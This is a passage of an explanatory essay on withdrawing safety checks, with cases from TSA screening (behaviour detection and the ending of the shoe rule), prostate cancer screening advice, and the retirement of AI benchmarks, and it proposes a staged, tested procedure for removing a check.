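Some safety measures with invisible benefits get little political protection, though. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, even though a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. The benefits of an airport checkpoint may be invisible too, but voters can see the checkpoint itself. Officials who fear blame therefore have more reason to keep visible checks, whether or not they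 work better than invisible ones.

### Laws, jobs and old promises

Sometimes officials keep a check because the law requires it. Congress ordered the Energy Department to polygraph 13,000 people after the department's own secretary had said that 800 would be enough. The people who know how badly such a check performs can't drop it themselves, so someone has to persuade lawmakers to spend time on it.

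In *Policy Termination as a Political Process* (1976), Eugene Bardach looked at why governments so rarely end policies. People whose careers and businesses depend on a policy fight harder to keep it than anyone else fights to end it. Officials dislike admitting they were wrong, and politicians gain little from closing something down. He thought ending a policy was easier after a change of administration, in turbulent times, when the ideas behind the policy had lost credibility, when someone cushioned the losses of those who depended on it, or when its designers had planned for its end.

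An agency can even have a financial reason to keep its own check inconvenient. From 2013, Americans who joined the TSA's PreCheck scheme could keep their shoes on at airports, for about $78 every five years, according to Axios' *TSA's shoe removal rule gets the boot* (2025). Relaxing the ordinary rules makes such a scheme harder to sell. The fees therefore gave the TSA one more reason not to hurry to drop the shoe rule, though this doesn't show that it kept the rule because of them.

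### When caution is reasonable

The best-known argument for leaving old safeguards alone comes from G. K. Chesterton's *The Thing* (1929). A reformer finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. Chesterton replies that a person who can't see its use isn't fit to remove it, and should find out why somebody built it.

Safety checks often have benefits that nobody documented. If polygraph interviews prompt admissions even when the charts are worthless, an agency that drops the whole procedure loses those admissions. Caution is also sensible if the harm could be enormous or the check would be hard to rebuild, as with Meta's American fact-checkers.

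But Chesterton told the reformer to investigate the fence, not to keep it forever. An institution that has run a check for ten years without learning what it does is partly to blame for its ignorance. Rahmanan argues that after 25 years the TSA should be able to tell Americans which of its inconveniences make them safer.

Waiting to see whether an attack happens won't answer the question. By the 3/*n* rule from the discussion of red teams, five years without an attack rule out only rates above about 0.6 attacks a year. That is four times the 0.15 attempts a year that Stewart and Mueller assumed. An institution that wants to learn sooner has to run its own tests.

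### Behaviour detection: a decade of bad audits

The TSA began using behaviour detection officers, who look for signs of stress or deception, in the 2007 fiscal year, before anyone had validated the method. GAO (2010) asked for an independent panel of experts to examine the study meant to validate the programme. That study, finished in 2011, compared passengers the officers had picked out with passengers chosen at random, and reported that the officers did better. GAO later found problems in how the TSA had collected the data.

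The comparison with random selection was a good idea, though the data were poor. But it had to measure success by arrests and forbidden items, because there were too few terrorists to count. An officer who is good at spotting nervous drug smugglers may not be good at spotting a bomber.

By late 2013 the TSA had spent about $900 million on its behaviour detection programme, according to GAO's *TSA Should Limit Future Funding for Behavior Detection Activities* (2013). GAO also examined reviews of more than 400 studies, which found that people detect deception from behaviour about as well as chance, or slightly better. It advised the TSA to limit funding until it had evidence that the programme worked. The Department of Homeland Security refused, partly because it disagreed with GAO's analysis of the behavioural signs, so GAO referred the matter to Congress. GAO later marked the recommendation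 as implemented, citing the department's 2015 appropriations act.

The programme continued, and in 2017 GAO examined a revised list of 36 signs and found that the TSA had no valid evidence for 28 of them. Only three of the 178 sources the agency submitted in support of its list provided sufficient evidence, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *TSA Unable to Scientifically Validate Behavior Detection Program* (2017). About 2,660 officers were still doing the work. Their numbers had fallen, but The Fiscal Times' *TSA Agents Ferreting Out Terrorists May Be Flying Blind* attributes the cuts mostly to saving money.

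Missing evidence doesn't prove that the officers were useless, though Stewart and Mueller estimated only about five cents of benefit for each dollar spent. Because the TSA had deployed the method first and planned to validate it later, the auditors had to show that it failed, when the agency should have had to show that it worked.

The TSA soon moved the specialists into its ordinary screening workforce, which made the change easier on them in the way Bardach described. Behaviour detection no longer had its own budget line or job title, but trained screeners were still using it in 2019, when GAO reviewed the TSA's safeguards against unlawful profiling. It could therefore still affect which passengers were searched.

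### The end of the shoe rule

Richard Reid tried to blow up a flight from Paris to Miami in December 2001 with explosives hidden in his shoes. The US government began requiring passengers to take off their shoes in 2006, and the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, ended the rule nationwide on 8 July 2025.

The department cited comfort and safety as its reasons. Its press release, reproduced in ABQ Sunport's *No More Bare Feet* (2025), promised more "hospitality" and shorter waits. Noem said that officials had evaluated the equipment at each airport and were "fully confident" in it. Ali (2025) reports in *Homeland Security ends mandatory shoe removal at airport screening* that Noem also pointed to other layers of security, including extra officers, new scanners and the REAL ID rules on identity documents.

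Some of those layers don't do what the old rule did. An identity check can't find explosives in a shoe, and Reid travelled on his own passport. Only the scanners could replace the rule, so the decision depended on whether they could detect explosives in shoes. Noem mentioned a pilot programme, according to K-LOVE's *Effective Immediately* (2025), but a pilot can easily show that queues move faster without showing that screeners would find a bomb.

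The change was also abrupt. Some airports had stopped enforcing the rule before the announcement, and Michigan Public's *Shoes off at the airport?* (2025) quotes a traveller at LaGuardia who started to take off their shoes and got shouted at. The TSA could have run a useful experiment by choosing the early airports at random and sending testers through both those airports and the ones still enforcing the rule. It could also have used PreCheck at any time in the previous 12 years, by having testers carry the same hidden device through lanes with and without the rule.

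Seven weeks after the announcement, the department's inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, sent Noem an urgent warning about what his covert testers had found. He sent it on 26 August 2025, according to an April 2026 letter included in *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem’s Reckless ‘Shoes On’ Airport Screening Policy*, from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office. The letter also quotes press reports that certain body scanners "can't scan shoes" and that the new policy had inadvertently created a vulnerability. Most such scanners look for threats on the body and not inside footwear, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*.

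Noem testified that the department had carried out all of the inspector general's recommendations. Cuffari wrote in March 2026 that his office had received no evidence of this, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. Duckworth, a Democrat, demanded that the old rule be restored until the inspector general had tested a fix. The new secretary, Markwayne Mullin, was still defending the policy in November, when he told a House hearing that it had never put travellers at risk, according to Price's 2026 Fox News report, *Mullin defends TSA shoes-on policy after congressman calls classified briefing ‘very concerning’*.

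The test results are classified, so the public doesn't know how often the scanners miss a device in a shoe, or how many airports have the weaker machines. Ending the rule may have been right even if the scanners are vulnerable. Suppose the rule had delayed 600 million passengers a year by 20 seconds each, and that their time is worth $45 an hour (all invented figures). Ending it would save $150 million a year. If a successful bombing costs $25 billion, as Stewart and Mueller assumed, that saving would justify raising the yearly chance of one by up to 0.6 percentage points.

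By Stewart and Mueller's figures, that chance was about 1% a year while the rule was in force, based on 0.15 attempts a year, each with a 6.9% chance of success. If bombers learned to use shoes and checkpoints became useless against them, each attempt would have a 9.9% chance and the yearly risk would be about 1.5%. Ending the rule would still be worthwhile, but only just. If the known gap also encouraged 15% more attempts, it would no longer be worthwhile. Faster queues could therefore justify some loss of detection, but that depends on how much the rule deters attempts, and neither Noem nor her critics have offered a measurement of this.

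### Prostate screening: advice withdrawn, then partly restored

There is much better data on one withdrawal in medicine. In 2012 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel that grades preventive care, advised against routine screening for prostate cancer with the PSA blood test at any age. In 2018 it advised that men aged 55 to 69 should each decide with their doctor whether to be screened, but it still advised against screening men of 70 and over.

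The two statements came with estimates of what happens when doctors screen 1,000 men.

| Per 1,000 men screened | 2012 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from prostate cancer avoided | 0 to 1 over 10 years | About 1.3 over 13 years |
| Men spared a cancer that spreads | Not included | About 3 |
| Men with erectile dysfunction after treatment | 29 | 50 |
| Men with incontinence after treatment | 18 | 15 |

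The task force gave two main reasons for changing its mind. A large European trial had followed its patients for longer, which made the benefit more certain. More doctors were also using active surveillance, which means monitoring a low-risk cancer and treating it only if it grows. The share of American men with low-risk cancer who chose surveillance rose from about 10% in 2005–2009 to about 40% in 2010–2013.

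The new verdict is easier to justify by what follows a positive test than by the table, where the estimated benefit was only slightly above the top of the old range and the estimate for erectile dysfunction had gone up. A test that finds many harmless cancers does a lot of damage if every positive result leads to surgery, but the same test with the same error rates does less if many of those men can safely wait. The doctors had improved the response to a flag, which can matter as much as improving the check itself.

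The effect of the 2012 advice was also disputed. Jemal and colleagues (2015) found that the share of men over 50 who had a recent PSA test fell from 37.8% in 2010 to 30.8% in 2013. Diagnoses of cancer that had already spread then rose, and many urologists blamed the drop in testing. The timing fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the rise had begun before 2012 and better scans can also find spread that doctors would once have missed.

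The European trial found fewer deaths among men invited for screening, while a large American trial found no difference. Shoag, Mittal and Hu (2016) showed that about 90% of the men in the American trial's control group had taken a PSA test before or during the trial, so it compared two heavily tested groups, one tested slightly more than the other. For an institution planning to withdraw a check, a comparison group is useful only if it really goes without that check.

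The benefit also took a long time to appear. After 13 years, screening in the European trial had prevented one death for every 781 men invited. After 23 years, it had prevented one for every 456 (Roobol et al., 2025). An institution that withdrew such a check and looked at deaths five years later would see almost none of the harm, however great it was.

The task force could change course fairly easily because it regularly reviews its advice and grades each recommendation, so revisions are part of its normal work. Noem, however, had announced the end of the shoe rule as an achievement, and Mullin, who inherited the policy, could reverse it only by admitting that the department had left a gap open. Fear of blame discourages officials from removing a check, and it can also discourage them from restoring one.

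### A procedure for withdrawing a check

Before an institution starts using a check, it should write down the criteria for retiring it, while nobody's career depends on keeping it. The criteria need a numerical threshold, a deadline and a named person who decides. For example, an agency might retire a screening programme after three years unless covert tests show that it catches at least 10% of the threats that other layers miss. If behaviour detection had begun on those terms, the TSA would have had to produce its evidence by 2010.

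Next, the institution can keep running the check for a while without using its results to make decisions. A university can have lecturers judge essays without seeing the AI detector's scores, then compare their judgments with the scores. This shows which cases only the detector flagged and how many of those flags were right. If students think the scores still count, the detector still deters them during the trial, so the trial can't measure how much deterrence the university would lose by withdrawing it.

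Nobody should let a suspected bomb through for the sake of an experiment. For dangerous threats, the institution can instead put the doubtful check last and hide it from the officers running the earlier layers. Every planted device that reaches the check has been missed by all the other layers, so the share it finds is the detection rate (*s*) that the formula needs. If it finds none of several hundred such devices, its detection value is close to zero.

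Institutions should remove a check in stages, choosing at random which sites go first. Suppose the TSA had picked 20 similar airports, ended the shoe rule at ten of them and run 40 covert tests at each of the 20. That would give 400 tests in each group, about enough to notice a ten-point fall in detection, as in the earlier experiment on false reassurance. The TSA would need more if results varied a lot between airports. An announced trial can also exaggerate the harm of a full removal, because attackers who learned which airports had dropped the rule could move their attacks there.

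Any replacement has to be working before the old check stops. If the reports about its scanners are right, the department stopped its old check too early. Iraq made the same mistake when it withdrew its fake bomb detectors while vehicles with real scanners sat in garages. The replacement also has to catch the same threat, so it must be tested against the item the old check was meant to find. If there is no replacement, the institution should say so and explain why it accepts the risk.

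After a check is withdrawn, someone has to watch for harm, using measures that respond quickly. Covert tests can show a change within months, cancers that have spread appear years before deaths do, and complaints or near misses may come even sooner. The institution should also watch the remaining checks. Removing a weak check might make guards elsewhere more careful, or it might take away an interview or a pause that they had quietly relied on.

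Before removing a check, the institution should write down what result would bring it back, because the person who ordered the removal will be a poor judge of the results. This trigger must also allow for chance. Suppose officers normally find half of planted devices, testers plant 100 each quarter, and the check returns if officers find fewer than 40. If detection hasn't changed, this will happen by chance in about 2% of quarters. If detection has fallen to 35%, the chance of this happening in the first quarter is about 83%. The institution must keep the equipment, the training materials and some experienced staff until the trial ends, or it won't be able to restore the check.

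This procedure is excessive for a cheap check on a minor harm. A shop that wants to stop searching bags can just stop, then count its stock. The staging and testing are worthwhile when a mistake could kill people or take years to show up.

### Who should know about the change

Secrecy can protect deterrence when it hides something an attacker could use. A tax office that stops auditing one kind of return gains nothing by announcing it. In a staged withdrawal, hiding which sites have dropped the check discourages attackers from choosing them. Such secrets don't last if thousands of people go through the check. Every passenger could see that the shoe rule had ended, so the department could hide only which scanners were weak.

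The department's handling of the inspector general's findings went far beyond that. In September 2025 it had a key finding classified as Top Secret and restricted it to 13 people designated by Noem: three members of Congress, two of the inspector general's staff, seven department employees and one person in the Executive Office of the President. CBS News reported that the TSA's leaders were not among them, although their agency would have to fix the problem. Cuffari repeatedly asked the department to relax the limits and got no answer. The department missed a legal deadline of 30 January 2026 to say whether it agreed with his report and what it would do.

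However, the acting head of the TSA, Ha Nguyen McNeill, had testified that she read the final report in November 2025 and agreed with its findings, according to the letter from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office. She may have seen the report without the restricted finding. If she saw the whole report, the secrecy explains even less of the delay.

The department could have kept the details from attackers and still told the people responsible for repairs. A check's operator and auditor need the full results, and a legislative committee needs enough to judge the response. The public can safely know that a serious finding exists, when the auditors reported it and whether anyone has fixed it. After Duckworth's demand, CBS News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its "shoes-on" policy* could describe the fixes only as "open and unresolved." By then the press had made the weakness public, so the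 restrictions were mainly slowing down the repair.

Secrecy about a change should therefore have an expiry date, and an independent person should be able to see everything. If officials want to extend the secrecy, they should have to tell that person what an attacker would gain from the information, and embarrassment to the department should not count as a reason.

### Retiring an AI benchmark

A benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing AI models, is much easier to withdraw than an airport rule because withdrawing it doesn't make an attack on an aircraft more likely. Yet benchmarks also tend to stay in use too long. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deprecating Benchmarks* that AI companies have little reason to drop tests that make their models look good, while the people who built the tests want to protect their work and reputations. Switching to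 a new test also breaks continuity with old rankings. "Deprecating" a benchmark means that people stop using it to evaluate current and future models.

The paper proposes seven criteria. It also distinguishes partial deprecation, which repairs or removes the faulty parts, from full deprecation.

| Criterion | What has gone wrong | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Scores are so near the ceiling that they no longer show much | Left open |
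| Contamination | Models have memorised the answers | Often partial: remove leaked questions |
| Statistical bias | A model can score well by exploiting unbalanced data | Often partial: rebalance the data |
| Annotation errors | Too many of the official answers are wrong | Depends how many |
| Task obsolescence | The task no longer matters or is effectively solved | Usually full |
| Invalidated assumptions | The test simplifies real use in a way that no longer holds | Usually full |
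| Semantic drift | The meaning of the task or its labels has changed | Left open |

A test's errors can be concentrated in the part that matters most for safety. San Joaquin and colleagues cite a study of MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, that found errors in 6.49% of questions overall but in 57% of the virology questions it examined. A partial deprecation could withdraw the virology questions and keep the rest.

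In the first step, assessment, the benchmark's owners regularly check scores, read published criticism and ask users about problems. When a government body or industry group makes the decision instead, the owners can appeal, and independent experts should review the case. Outside bodies need this power because academic groups run out of money and abandon their tests. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a safety institute asks a university group to retire a test of whether models can help make controlled chemicals, gets no reply by a set deadline, and retires the test itself.

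The second step is to publish a report that explains the fault and how to interpret old scores, gives the timetable, and names an alternative if there is one. Researchers can still get permission to use the retired test. The next step is to notify users, preferably through the channels where the benchmark was published, with direct messages to anyone whose safety evaluation depends on it. San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that the EU's AI Office could keep official lists of retired tests and require companies to update the documents that describe their models.

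A recommended replacement can itself fail quickly. A partly fictional sample report announces the partial retirement of the original SWE-bench in May 2025, gives users six months to switch, and recommends SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, three months after the imagined deadline. Withdrawal plans for AI tests therefore need frequent reviews, and the recommended alternative needs its own retirement criteria from the start. San Joaquin and colleagues ask developers to prepare a deprecation plan when they create a benchmark, but at minimum the plan only has to cover archiving its data and code.

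The framework sets no numerical thresholds, which San Joaquin and colleagues say are beyond the paper's scope. They compare their criteria to case law, which develops through precedent. A single number would hardly suit both a quiz with 10,000 questions and a laboratory trial with 20 people. But without a threshold, a company can call a test saturated when the score is inconvenient and informative when the score looks good. The owner of a particular test can set a threshold for it. On a test with 500 questions, for example, the difference between scores of 95% and 96% could be due to chance, because the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points if the scores are independent. The owner could promise to stop using the test to rank models once the top five have stayed within 2.6 points of one another, or two standard errors, for six months.

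A test that helps decide whether a company may release a model needs a stricter rule. San Joaquin and colleagues ask for an alternative "if any exist", which is reasonable for a ranking. But if a company retires its only test for help with biological weapons without a replacement, it removes a check on release without having learned that the model is safe. The retirement criteria for such a test should specify what happens until a new one is ready. The cautious default is to apply the safeguards that a dangerous result would have required, which would also give the company a reason to build the new test before the old one stops being useful.
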